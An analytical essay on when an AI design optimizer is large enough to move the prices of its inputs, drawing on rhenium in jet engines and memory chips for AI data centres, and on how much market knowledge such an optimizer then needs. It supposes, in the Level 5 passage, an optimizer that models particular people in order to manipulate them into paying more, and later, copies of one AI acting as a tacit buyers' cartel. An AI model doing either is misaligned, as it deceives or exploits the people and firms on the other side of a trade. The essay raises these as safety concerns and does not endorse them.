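# When an Optimizer Is Large Enough to Move Prices: How Much It Must Know About the Market

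## Price takers, price makers and the question about AI

In economics, a price taker is a buyer or seller whose choices are too small to change the market price, or who acts as if they were. A price maker's choices change the price it pays or receives. An engineer choosing an alloy for a pump housing is a price taker. The engineer has a table of the strength, density, corrosion resistance and price per kilogram of each candidate alloy, and works out which one does the job for the least money. If the table lists a stainless steel at $4 a kilogram, the engineer can use that price whether the housing weighs three kilograms or five. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about the steel mills, their owners or their other customers to do the calculation.

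A company that makes jet engines also chooses alloys, but some of them contain rhenium, a very rare metal that helps nickel alloys stay strong at high temperature. More than 80 percent of the rhenium consumed worldwide goes into such alloys, mainly for turbine blades, according to the US Geological Survey's *Rhenium*. The world produces only about 70 tonnes a year, including scrap and recycling, according to the price-reporting agency Argus. Few companies build large jet engines. If one of them switches its blades from an alloy with 3 percent rhenium to one with 6 percent, it needs twice as much of the metal per blade, and the price it looked up before the decision may well be wrong afterward, because the price now depends partly on the design.

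Duclos (2010), in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight*, told the US Congress that the price of rhenium rose six-fold between 2005 and 2008, and that the engine maker General Electric (GE) responded by developing alloys with half the usual amount of rhenium, or none. GE also scores the elements it buys by how much a shortage would hurt, and slides from General Electric (2012) list GE's share of world use among the inputs to that score. GE uses this share to gauge its exposure to a shortage, but it is also a first clue to how far GE's own orders move the price. The share is presumably tiny for most of the 70 or more elements in GE's products.

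### The terms in one small market

An invented market illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose the mines and recyclers of some metal offer 100 tonnes a year at $1,000 a kilogram and 105 tonnes at $1,200. One large firm buys 30 tonnes. All the other buyers together take 70 tonnes at $1,000 but only 65 at $1,200, because some of them switch to another material.

Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity offered when the price rises by one percent. When the price rises 20 percent, sellers offer 5 percent more metal, so the elasticity is 0.25. The residual supply curve shows the price one buyer faces at each quantity it might buy, after everyone else has responded. The large firm can buy 30 tonnes at $1,000 (100 offered minus 70 bought by others) or 40 tonnes at $1,200 (105 minus 65). Price impact is the change in price that a trader's trading causes. If the firm raises its order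 from 30 tonnes to 40, its price impact is $200 a kilogram.

The firm's bill then goes from $30 million to $48 million. Based on a price list that still showed $1,000, the ten additional tonnes would cost $10 million. They actually cost $18 million, because the firm now pays the higher price on the first 30 tonnes as well. A laboratory that orders an extra 10 kilograms of the same metal also moves the price, but only by about 20 cents on $1,000. Treating a buyer as a price taker is nearly always an approximation, and for the laboratory it is an excellent one.

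Let q(x) be the amount of the metal that a design x requires. The price taker minimises p × q(x) plus the design's other costs, where p is a constant that somebody can type in. The price maker has to minimise P(q(x)) × q(x) plus those other costs, where P is a function that gives the price for the quantity bought. The difficulty is in obtaining P and deciding how much information about the market it has to contain.

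Selling works the same way in reverse. A toolmaker that can sell 1,000 grinders a week at $90, or 1,500 at $80, faces a residual demand curve through those two points. If a redesign requires the toolmaker to sell more grinders, it must also lower its price.

A buyer can be a price taker even when prices change a great deal. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) gives the contract price of one common memory chip as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. The rise badly hurt small phone companies, but a company of that size was still a price taker because its own orders had almost no effect on the price. Its engineers needed current prices and perhaps a forecast, but they didn't need to model the company's own effect on the market.

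The largest buyers of memory are in a different position. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix were aiming to start 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the working memory of computers, to support its Stargate data centres. (Wafers are the silicon discs from which chips are cut.) TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025) cites press reports that this volume could be as much as 40 percent of world output. The agreements were preliminary and the volume was only a target, but a buyer planning purchases on that scale could not sensibly take last month's chip price as given.

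Supply in this market barely responds to price in the short run. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported that revenue from NAND, the memory that stores files in phones and data centres, rose around 400 percent in a year while the number of bits shipped rose 14 percent. Revenue was therefore about five times as high on 1.14 times the bits, so the average price per bit rose about 4.4-fold. If only demand had shifted, the supply elasticity would be roughly 0.09 (using logarithms, because the price change is so large). Suppliers' costs and the mix of products may have shifted too, so this estimate is rough, but it is far below 1.

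The memory market also shows why a buyer should care more about residual supply than total supply. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes AI companies and cloud providers signing three- to five-year agreements with the manufacturers. A forecast by the market research firm IDC, summarised in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), puts supply agreements and locked-in AI orders at about half of available capacity. On either figure, a newcomer is bidding for what remains, and buyers under contract have less reason than others to give up chips when the price rises.

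### Why this bears on AI safety

A design optimizer is a system that searches for the best design of a product or plant under a stated objective, which usually includes cost. Some AI safety researchers would like very capable optimizers to work without human models, which are internal representations of how people think, choose or behave. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argued for more work on this approach, partly because people can better trust their own check of a design when the system that produced it has not learned what they tend to approve. They granted that even tasks that look neutral reveal some information about people. A price list seems to suit an optimizer without human models, because the price of nickel reflects the plans, costs and worries of thousands of people, but the optimizer receives only the number.

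Whether the arrangement survives when the optimizer is a large buyer depends on what has to replace the number.

### Six levels of market knowledge

The replacement can be modest or very elaborate. It helps to number the possibilities, with the invented metal as the example.

0. A fixed price. The metal costs $1,000 a kilogram. This is all that the pump engineer and the laboratory need.

1. One slope. Around the present order of 30 tonnes, each additional tonne adds $20 to the price per kilogram. That is a single number more than level 0, and it already lets a buyer use the standard formula for monopsony, a market in which one buyer is large enough to lower the price by buying less.

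2. A whole supply curve. The slope may be $20 a tonne up to 40 tonnes and $100 a tonne beyond that, once the recyclers have run out of scrap. An optimizer that compares a design needing 25 tonnes with one needing 60 has to have the curve, because a slope measured near 30 tonnes gives no warning of the steep part.

3. A curve that changes over time. Ten extra tonnes might add $200 to the price this year and only $60 once a new recycling plant opens. Today's price may also depend on what the firm bought last month. Delays of this sort can be long. In memory, IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and Duclos pointed out that developing and certifying a new alloy takes several years, so engine makers cannot quickly stop buying a metal that has become expensive. At this level the timing of purchases becomes part of the optimizer's problem.

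4. A model of rivals' costs and incentives. The optimizer now has an estimate of what the mine spends on each kilogram and of the price at which a competing engine maker would find it worthwhile to change alloys, and it computes what each of them will do if it wants profit.

5. A model of what particular people believe and will do. The head of purchasing at the competing engine maker thinks a shortage is coming, has a production line that must not stop, and will probably pay $1,600 if someone hints that the mine is nearly sold out.

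Levels 1 to 3 are response models, which predict how prices change with the optimizer's own choices but don't explain why. Level 0 is the limiting case, in which the predicted change is zero. Levels 4 and 5 are counterparty models, which represent the costs, beliefs or strategy of the suppliers, rivals or traders on the other side. The levels are ordered by kind of knowledge, not accuracy, so a well-measured slope can easily be more accurate than a fanciful theory of what a competitor is thinking.

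A response model leaves out where the firm's extra tonnes come from. In the invented market, when the price went from $1,000 to $1,200, the firm could get ten more tonnes because the mines and recyclers produced five more and the other buyers gave up five. The firm's supply curve would have the same two points if the mines and recyclers had produced all ten and the other buyers had given up none. This doesn't matter as long as nothing else changes. But suppose the other buyers sign contracts that commit them to 70 tonnes whatever the price. If they used to give up five tonnes, the firm can now get only 35 tonnes at $1,200. If they never gave up any, it can still get 40. Predicting the difference requires knowing the source of the extra tonnes, which the old curve doesn't show.

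Research on sellers gives a measured example of what level 4 can be worth. *Design for Market Systems* (Michalek, 2008) reviews attempts by engineering researchers in the 1990s to base design on decision theory. The researchers found that they could not solve many of their problems without a model of how the market would respond to a design. In later case studies of pain relievers, bathroom scales and angle grinders, Michalek and colleagues compared forecasts that let competitors change their prices after a new product arrived with forecasts that did not. Ignoring the competitors' reaction overstated expected profit by as much as 80 percent. That figure is the top of the range and comes from consumer goods with close rivals, so nobody should apply it to metals purchases. But the studies do show that a design that looks best at today's prices can be a poor choice once competitors respond to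 its launch.

Level 5 matters most where few people decide. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met around 50 Samsung executives in 2026, and that neither company had announced a supply deal. The terms of any such deal would depend on what the negotiators believed about each other's alternatives and about future prices, and a supply curve fitted to past sales doesn't include those beliefs. The chairman of the memory company Transcend expected prices to level off, while TrendForce expected further increases. A supplier who expects prices to level off will sign a long contract at today's price more readily than one who expects them to climb.

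Level 5 is a human model on any definition, but Level 4 is less clear. It need contain little psychology, since a mine's costs depend largely on geology, energy and wages, and the model assumes only that the owners want money. But Kumar and Garrabrant use the term broadly enough to include models of human behaviour that are not meant to capture what people value, and a model of a profit-seeking rival is at least a minimal example.

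Even a plain demand curve can be derived from a model of what people want. In the consumer-choice models that Michalek describes, each product gives a shopper some utility, u = v + ε, and the shopper picks the product with the highest u. The part v is a weighted sum of the product's attributes and its price, and ε is a random term for whatever the analyst cannot observe. Analysts choose the weights so that the predicted choices best match people's actual choices, so the weights partly describe what those people want. Adding up the predicted choices at each price gives a demand curve, which belongs at level 2. An optimizer could receive this curve without the weights, so the levels describe what the optimizer itself has, regardless of what other people or programs used to produce it.

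The question is how far scale and capability push a design optimizer up these levels. The effect of scale is easier to see, because an order for 30 tonnes out of 100 makes level 0 inadequate however simple the software that places it. This can happen even when no single firm is large. If a hundred firms each buy 0.3 percent of a metal, and all of them rely on copies of one AI system that switches to the same new alloy in the same month, the effect on the market is close to that of one order from a buyer with 30 percent.

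Capability has a less direct effect. A stronger optimizer searches more designs, so it is more likely to find one that relies heavily on whatever looks cheap on the price list. It may also learn to predict suppliers and rivals without being asked to, if that lowers its costs. If level 3 is enough even for the largest buyers, a powerful design system could trade in markets it dominates with no information about the people in them beyond some curves. But if good design at that scale requires level 5, whoever builds the system will have to choose between worse designs and a machine that models particular people to get a better price from them.

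## Checking whether an optimizer is large enough to move prices

Even a very large firm needs only a price list for most purchases. The operator of a design optimizer can identify the exceptions from a few numbers for each input, none of which describes a particular person. The figures for this check come from the invented metal market.

1. Find the optimizer's share of the market, s. The large firm buys 30 of the 100 tonnes, so s = 0.3.

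2. Find how strongly everyone else responds to the price. That takes the supply elasticity, ε, which is 0.25 here, and a matching figure for the other buyers, η, which is the percentage by which they cut their purchases when the price rises one percent. They took about 7 percent less when the price rose 20 percent, so η = 0.36.

3. Compute the price change. If the optimizer raises its order by one percent, the price rises by roughly m percent, where m = s / (ε + (1 − s)η). In this market m is 0.6, so a 10 percent larger order raises the price by about 6 percent.

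4. Compute what the firm loses by treating the price as fixed, and compare that with the cost of learning more about the market.

The formula for m comes from matching the firm's extra purchase to the metal that a higher price makes available. When the firm buys one percent more metal, it takes an extra s percent of the whole market's supply (0.3 tonnes out of 100 here). Each one percent rise in price increases production by ε percent and leads other buyers to give up (1 − s)η percent of the market's supply. If η is unknown, it can be set to zero, which overstates the price effect, so a purchase that still looks harmless needs no further analysis.

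Both elasticities are usually larger over several years than over several months. Once the new recycling plant in the invented market opens, ten extra tonnes add $60 to the price instead of $200, and m falls from 0.6 to 0.18. The value to use depends on how long the firm will keep buying. A firm making one batch of prototypes this spring needs the short-run value, while a firm choosing the alloy for a blade it will make for twenty years needs the higher value for the first few years and the lower one after that.

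### What a price taker loses

The loss is easy to calculate in a market with straight-line curves. Suppose the buyer's marginal value (what one more unit is worth to it) is 100 − q when it buys q units, and the price per unit is 20 + cq. Each extra unit then raises the price of every unit by c.

A price taker buys until its marginal value equals the price. With c = 0.5, it buys 53.3 units at 46.7 each. They are worth 3,911 to the buyer and cost 2,489, so it gains 1,422. A buyer that allows for its own effect on the price stops at 40 units, where the price is 40. It gets 711 less value but spends 889 less, so its gain rises to 1,600 at the sellers' expense.

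The general formula for the loss follows from looking at the last unit the price taker buys. That unit is worth exactly its price. But it has also raised the price of the other units by c each, which costs the buyer cq, so the buyer would be better off without it. If the buyer cuts its order one unit at a time, the harm done by the last remaining unit shrinks by 1 + 2c each time, because its value rises by 1 and its full cost falls by 2c. The harm reaches zero after cq/(1 + 2c) units. The total loss is the area of a triangle with height cq and that width:

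loss = c²q² / (2(1 + 2c)), where q is the price-taking quantity.

With c = 0.5, this gives a loss of 178 (1,600 − 1,422). The loss as a fraction of the best possible gain is (c/(1 + c))².

| Slope c | Order, ignoring own effect | Order, allowing for it | Gain forgone | Share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 0.08 | 0.0025% |
| 0.05 | 76.2 | 72.7 | 6.6 | 0.23% |
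| 0.5 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 178 | 11% |
| 1 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 267 | 25% |
| 2 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 284 | 44% |

A small buyer buys slightly too many units and loses slightly on each extra one, so its total loss is the product of two small numbers. Raising the slope tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, increases both numbers, which is why the percentage loss rises almost fiftyfold.

Real buyers rarely know their marginal value as a formula, but the loss, which is the area of the same triangle, can also be written in terms of m. Let e be the percentage by which the optimizer would cut its own use of the metal if the price rose one percent. The loss as a share of its spending on the metal is then approximately e × m² / (2(1 + 2em)). For the firm buying 30 tonnes, with e = 1, the loss is about 8 percent of a $30 million bill, or $2.5 million a year. For a laboratory buying 10 kilograms, it is about a hundredth of a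 cent. When e is 1, the loss is below one percent of spending as long as m is below about one sixth.

The loss from ignoring price effects depends on e. A firm whose only workable alloy requires exactly 30 tonnes loses nothing, because it would buy 30 tonnes anyway, though it will get its budget wrong. A firm with alternatives loses 3 percent of its spending if e is 0.2 and 12 percent if e is 3. A more capable optimizer finds more ways to design around an expensive metal, so it loses more by using a fixed price list than a less capable one with the same market share.

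These formulas assume that the curves are roughly straight and that the price taker at least knows the price at which the market will settle. An optimizer that plans from last month's price can do worse, and one that repeatedly looks up the price and re-solves may never converge.

### When large markets make price-taking safe

Economists usually defend the price-taking assumption by pointing out that many markets have a large number of participants. Suppose ten copies of the buyer trade in a market with ten times the supply, so that the price is 20 plus half the average order. If the other nine keep their orders fixed, each unit the tenth orders raises the price by only 0.05, and the tenth could improve its gain by about 0.2 percent. With a hundred copies, the possible improvement is 0.0025 percent.

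Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved a much more general result. A consumer can generally gain by misreporting its demand, given everyone else's reports. But the possible gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, if the economy grows by adding copies of the same consumers. It also goes to zero if the economy approaches a limit at which prices vary continuously, so that a small change in demand cannot make the price jump. Some real markets do set prices from reported demands. The New York Stock Exchange computes its opening price this way, as *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) notes.

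That theorem gives no rate, and an engineer buying in a market with 40 other customers needs one. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, found a condition under which one trader's effect on the price shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of traders. For a single good, each buyer's demand must fall by at least some minimum amount for each unit rise in price. Earlier work by Azevedo and Budish, which Watt summarises, covers more kinds of market but guarantees only that the expected gain from misreporting shrinks at close to 1/√N. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 traders the first rate gives 0.01 percent and the second 1 percent.

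Watt also constructs a market where one buyer can move the price no matter how many other buyers there are. There are N units for sale. Every buyer except one wants a single unit and will pay up to $1 for it, while the remaining buyer wants 2 − p units at price p. If everyone reports honestly, the price is $1 and this buyer gets one unit. If it instead claims to want one unit and to value it at almost nothing, the price falls to almost nothing and it still gets the unit. This works even with a million buyers because nobody else responds to price changes below $1. The other buyers take the same number of units and the supply is fixed, so ε and η are both zero in that range.

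If the buyers' values differ, the problem mostly disappears. In another of Watt's examples, the values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and one buyer can move the price by at most the gap between two neighbouring values. With a hundred buyers, that gap averages about 0.01.

Electricity markets fall between the two examples, because generators offer power in blocks and the supply curve rises in steps. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) shows that a consumer who under-reports demand gains only if total demand is close to the edge of a step. Both the chance of that and the largest possible gain shrink as one over the square root of the number of participants. An average slope describes such a market badly, since an extra order usually leaves the price unchanged but occasionally moves it a whole step.

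The results are also weaker for a firm that sells in the markets where it buys. When buyers only spend fixed budgets, strategic behaviour can multiply a buyer's payoff by only a fairly small factor, but *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) finds no upper limit on that factor once participants bring goods to trade. That is a worst case over all possible markets, so it doesn't show that a typical firm would gain much. Still, a manufacturer that buys a metal and also sells recovered scrap should check whether its purchases or its sales are large enough to move prices.

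A trader's information can affect prices as much as the size of its trades. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* studies producers whose behaviour reveals some of their private information to others. This gives them influence over the price when there are only a few of them, but the influence fades as the economy grows. A company widely believed to have the best forecast of chip demand could therefore move the price more than you would expect from its market share.

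Firms that trade repeatedly might also learn to keep prices high by watching and punishing one another. Green's *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* shows that in a market with many firms, each firm's actions are too hard to observe for this to last, unless information is extraordinarily precise. This exception may matter more if software comes to monitor every trade.

### General Electric and rhenium

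GE's screening matrix for scarce elements is a similar check. Duclos told Congress it was a modified version of a tool that the US National Research Council published in 2008. GE gives each element two scores. The first, for price and supply risk, covers the balance of supply and demand, past price swings, geopolitics and whether the element is a by-product of something else. The second, for how much a shortage would hurt GE, combines GE's share of world use, how badly its products need the element and how much revenue those products bring in. GE studies the elements that score high on both in more depth and makes a detailed plan for them.

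A company can buy a large share of a metal's world supply while spending only a small part of its budget on it, so comparing use with world supply picks out metals that a ranking by cost would miss. GE was spending about $4 billion a year on metals and alloys. *Rhenium: Is it Critical?* (Lipmann Walton, 2010), a metal trader's account, puts the peak price of rhenium at $12,000 a kilogram in August 2008 and mine output at 45 tonnes a year. Even at that price, a full year's output would have cost only $540 million.

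Rhenium supply barely responds to price in the short run, because rhenium is a by-product of molybdenum, which comes largely from copper mines, and miners don't dig more copper to get a little more rhenium. In 2025 its price rose 90 percent and estimated mine output rose 1 percent, according to USGS, which would make the elasticity about 0.02 if nothing else had changed. Recycling adds some flexibility, but industry sources told the agency that recyclers need prices consistently above $3,000 a kilogram to cover their costs, and the 2025 average was $2,600. The supply curve therefore probably bends at around $3,000, and a slope measured below that price won't show the bend.

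Even the buyer's market share can be hard to measure. USGS puts mine output alone at 81 tonnes, after large revisions for China, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and recycling at another 20 to 25. Argus's total, including recycling, was about 70. An engine maker buying 15 tonnes therefore has 21 percent of the market by Argus's count and between 14 and 15 percent by USGS's. Dividing either share by an elasticity anywhere near 0.02 gives a large price effect, so the buyer is large enough to move prices under both estimates.

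GE did much more than order less rhenium. Its standard alloy, René N5, contained 3 percent rhenium. The replacement, N515, contains 1.5 percent, and another alloy, N500, contains none. *Rhenium reduction* (Fink, Miller and Konitzer, 2010) reported that the new low-rhenium alloy kept the properties of the older generation. GE also remelted casting scrap and recovered rhenium from used parts. The National Research Council's matrix may not have done much to reveal the problem, since the price had already been climbing for years when the matrix was published.

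Lipmann Walton, which sold rhenium, objected that GE's scientists had shown N515 to match N5 in oxidation resistance at 1,175 °C, but that the largest engines run hotter and still need alloys with 3 or 6 percent rhenium. The objection was partly right. The next year, however, Lipmann Walton (2011) acknowledged that the new alloys were making inroads in engines for single-aisle aircraft, which were expected to be 69 percent of new planes, so the alloys could reach a large part of the market even if the hottest engines never switched to them.

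Afterward the price fell for years, and in 2020 USGS recorded a ninth consecutive annual decline, to about $1,000 a kilogram. The data don't separate the causes of the decline. The redesigned alloys must have helped, but so did recycling, and the 2008 price was a spike that would probably have come down anyway.

Suppose an engine maker uses a quarter of the world's rhenium, and a redesign halves its need, which frees one eighth of the supply. If the elasticities in the formula for m add up to 0.5, the price falls by about a quarter. The maker would save half of its rhenium bill at the old price, but it actually saves 62.5 percent because the rhenium it still buys is cheaper. An optimizer using a fixed price would miss a fifth of the benefit, and might reject an alloy whose full savings would only just cover its development costs.

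### Many small buyers who act alike

The check can also fail because it covers only one firm at a time. Suppose the hundred firms that use copies of one AI system each buy 0.3 percent of the invented metal, and each raises its order by 20 percent. One firm's increase moves the price by about 0.1 percent, so each firm passes the check easily. If all the firms raise their orders in the same month, the price rises about 12 percent.

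The remedy differs from the one for a single large buyer, because each firm is small and would save almost nothing by cutting its own order. Each firm needs a better price forecast, one that includes the orders the other ninety-nine are about to place. The optimizer's supplier is well placed to add up those orders, but a single customer usually can't.

This gives the supplier an awkward choice, because the program that earns its customers more also makes them act as a buyers' cartel, even if none of them has spoken to another. In the market with ten copies of the buyer, a forecast of 46.7 leads each copy to buy 53.3 units and gain 1,422. If the supplier instead programs every copy to act as though it faced the whole group's slope of 0.5, each buys 40 units and gains 1,600.

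So the share in the first step should include everyone likely to make the same change at the same time, whether or not they use the same software, since firms with similar business plans can produce the same effect.

### Memory chips in 2025 and 2026

The companies building AI data centres had similar plans, and all needed memory. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) put DRAM revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and noted that cloud companies were relatively insensitive to price, which pushed other buyers to raise their bids. A year later, quarterly revenue was $192.6 billion, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The steepest increase came early in 2026, when TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 90 to 95 percent in a single quarter, as I-Connect007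 reported.

TrendForce attributed the memory price rises of the third quarter of 2026 mainly to North American cloud companies, which had signed long-term agreements and then ordered more server memory beyond those agreements. Several of these companies are each big enough to move the price alone, so memory isn't purely a market of many small buyers. But no single company's share explains an increase of this size.

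The companies that caused the price increase also had to pay it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending grows 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027. Those forecasts imply that spending on memory will more than double in 2027 and spending on everything else will fall by about 9 percent. A company that planned its data centres at 2025 memory prices would have got the budget badly wrong, even if it had measured its own effect on prices perfectly.

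The annual figures for NAND gave a supply elasticity of roughly 0.09. The quarterly figures from Choi give about 0.4, since shipments rose 6 percent and the average price about 16 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. The annual estimate should be the higher one, because supply should respond more over a year than over a quarter. The likely explanation is that manufacturers ship more bits nearly every quarter whatever the price, as they complete factories and process improvements planned long before. When price growth slows, that steady increase in shipments produces a higher elasticity estimate.

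The Chinese manufacturer YMTC raised its share of NAND shipments by nearly 4 percentage points over the year, to 16 percent. That implies YMTC supplied over two fifths of the industry's annual growth in bits shipped, and that all other manufacturers together shipped only about 9 percent more. YMTC was already expanding rapidly, so some of its growth would probably have happened without the price rise. Excluding YMTC lowers the annual estimate to about 0.06.

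Changes in product mix bias the estimate in the other direction. Manufacturers sold a larger share of their output as expensive data-centre drives, which raises the average price per bit even if no product's price rises. Partly for this reason, SK hynix's average NAND price rose by more than 20 percent in the third quarter while shipments stayed flat. If half of the annual price increase (in logarithms) came from mix, the elasticity would be about 0.18 instead of 0.09.

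DRAM suppliers' own decisions also make the elasticity harder to estimate. They put most of their new capacity into server products, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Making high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors, also reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM, as TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) explains. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together take 87 percent of DRAM revenue, so a small increase in output may partly reflect their choice not to expand faster, and the supply curve could shift if that choice changes. A short-run elasticity of 0.1 is a reasonable working figure, but anything from 0.05 to 0.2 fits the evidence.

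Other buyers responded, but not by much. TechRadar reported that phone and PC shipments fell about 20 percent, while the contract price of a common DRAM chip rose more than fivefold. That suggests an η of about 0.13. Phone makers may also have put less memory in each phone, which would make the true figure higher.

Long-term contracts then shrink the group that can respond. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who put the committed share at about 70 percent for the two big Korean manufacturers, 60 percent for Micron and 50 percent for Kioxia. Micron itself gave lower figures, saying that its 16 agreements covered 20 percent of its DRAM and a third of its NAND, with more to come (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026, *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*). Not all of this capacity goes to AI companies, but Samsung has signed five-year deals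 with its five largest data centre customers, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026).

Suppose a company buys 5 percent of the world's memory without a contract. With price elasticities of 0.1 for supply and 0.13 for the other buyers' demand, a 10 percent larger order raises the price by about 2.2 percent if all the other buyers can adjust their purchases. If customers with 60 percent of the supply are under contract and take their full amount at any price, the same order raises the price by about 3.4 percent. Other buyers' contracts increase the company's effect on the price by about half, even though its share is the same.

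## What goes wrong when an optimizer ignores its own effect on prices

The earlier calculation of a price taker's loss assumed that the price taker knew the price at which the market would settle. In practice, a design optimizer usually has only the latest price. It picks the cheapest design at that price, and the firm's order for materials then changes the price. The next time the optimizer runs, it reads the new price and may pick a different design, which changes the price again.

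The straight-line market is enough to follow this loop. In that market, the buyer's marginal value is 100 − q and the price is 20 + cq. An optimizer orders 100 − p units if it treats the price p as fixed. Suppose c is 0.5 and the first price the optimizer receives is 20, the price when the buyer orders nothing.

| Round | Price read | Units ordered | Price paid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
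| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 45 | 55 | 47.5 | 1,375 |
| 6 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 46.25 | 1,444 |

In the first round the optimizer predicts a gain of 3,200 but gains nothing, because its own order triples the price. Its second order, 40 units, happens to be the best possible. It still raises the order to 60 in the next round, because another 20 units would be worth buying if the price stayed at 40. The swings halve every round, and the order settles at 53.3 units and the price at 46.7, which is the price-taking outcome.

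Now suppose c is 1.5. At a price of 68, the optimizer would order 32 units in every round, but the price starts just below that, at 66. The optimizer orders 34 units, then 29, 36.5, 25.3, 42.1, 16.8 and 54.8. By then the price is 102, more than the first unit is worth, so it orders nothing. The price falls back to 20, the optimizer orders 80 units, and each one costs 140. From then on it alternates between 80 units and none, and loses 6,400 every time it buys. A steady order of 20 units would have gained 800 in every round.

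The value of c that separates the two cases follows from one line of algebra. If the optimizer orders q units, the next price it reads is 20 + cq, so its next order is 80 − cq. The order that repeats itself is q* = 80/(1 + c), and for any other order

next order − q* = −c × (this order − q*).

Because of the minus sign, an order that is too large is followed by one that is too small. The distance from q* shrinks each round if c is below 1, stays the same if c is exactly 1, and grows if c is above 1. This is closely related to the cobweb model in economics, in which farmers plant according to last year's price.

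This buyer cuts its order by one unit whenever the price rises by 1. In general, the loop between a buyer's orders and the price settles only if e × m is below 1, where e is how strongly the buyer responds to the price and m is how strongly the buyer affects it. For the firm buying 30 tonnes of the invented metal, m = 0.6 and e = 1, so the loop settles. If a better optimizer finds more ways to design around the metal and e rises to 2, the product is 1.2, and the loop never settles for the same firm in the same market. For the hundred small firms that use copies of one AI system, m is the effect of the whole group on the price, so their orders can swing together even though no single firm moves the price.

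Smoothing is an easy way to stop the swings. If the optimizer moves only halfway toward its new order each round, then with c = 1.5 the distance from q* falls by three quarters each round. But the orders still settle at 32 units, where the gain is 512, rather than at the best order, 20.

### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name performative prediction, the theory of models whose use changes the data they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out the theory in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route home from a concert. So many drivers follow its advice that the route jams and is no longer the fastest.

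The theory writes D(θ) for the data that appear after somebody deploys a model with settings θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average loss on data D. Its two main targets are easy to confuse. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces:

θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)) over θ.

A model is performatively optimal if it does best when every model faces the data that it would itself produce:

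θ_optimal minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ.

In the market example, the "model" is the order q, the data are the price 20 + cq, and the loss is what the buyer pays minus what the units are worth. If the buyer treats the price as fixed when choosing q, it arrives at the stable order, which is the price-taking outcome q*. The full cost of the last unit rises to 20 + 2cq once the buyer allows for its own effect on the price, and the optimal order is then 80/(1 + 2c). With c = 0.5, the stable order is 53.3 units and the optimal order is 40, as before.

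A buyer that has settled at 53.3 units has no obvious reason to suspect a problem, because it pays the 46.7 it forecast and gets the same order when it reruns the optimizer. Yet it forgoes 178 of a possible 1,600. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out more generally that checking whether a model is stable requires only the model and the data it produces, while checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would have produced.

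### Which procedures reach which outcome

The oldest result in the field is that plain retraining, where developers repeatedly fit the best model to the latest data, converges to a unique stable model if a number called ρ is below 1. This number is how strongly the data respond to the model, times how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data, divided by how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the market example, the first factor is c and the other two are 1, so ρ = c. The theorem therefore requires c < 1, the same condition that separates the orders that settle from those that swing.

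When ρ is well above 1 and a model has many settings, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. If a small change in the model can make the data jump, a stable model need not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by letting the learner choose at random among the models it has used. They prove that this mixture is stable if the learner has no regret, however the data respond to the model. Regret is the learner's extra loss over all rounds compared with the best single choice on the same data, and "no regret" means that the average per round shrinks toward zero. Gradient descent, which takes a limited step toward lower loss each round, meets this condition when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The buyer that moves halfway each time is using a simple version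 of it. The result also covers several learners acting at once and data that depend on past models, so it applies to groups of firms and to markets where past actions still affect prices.

Having no regret is a weaker guarantee than it sounds for a large buyer, because regret is calculated at the prices that actually occurred. A buyer that orders 53.3 units at a price of 46.7 every round has no regret, since no other order would have been better at that price. But a smaller order would have lowered the price, and the calculation leaves that out.

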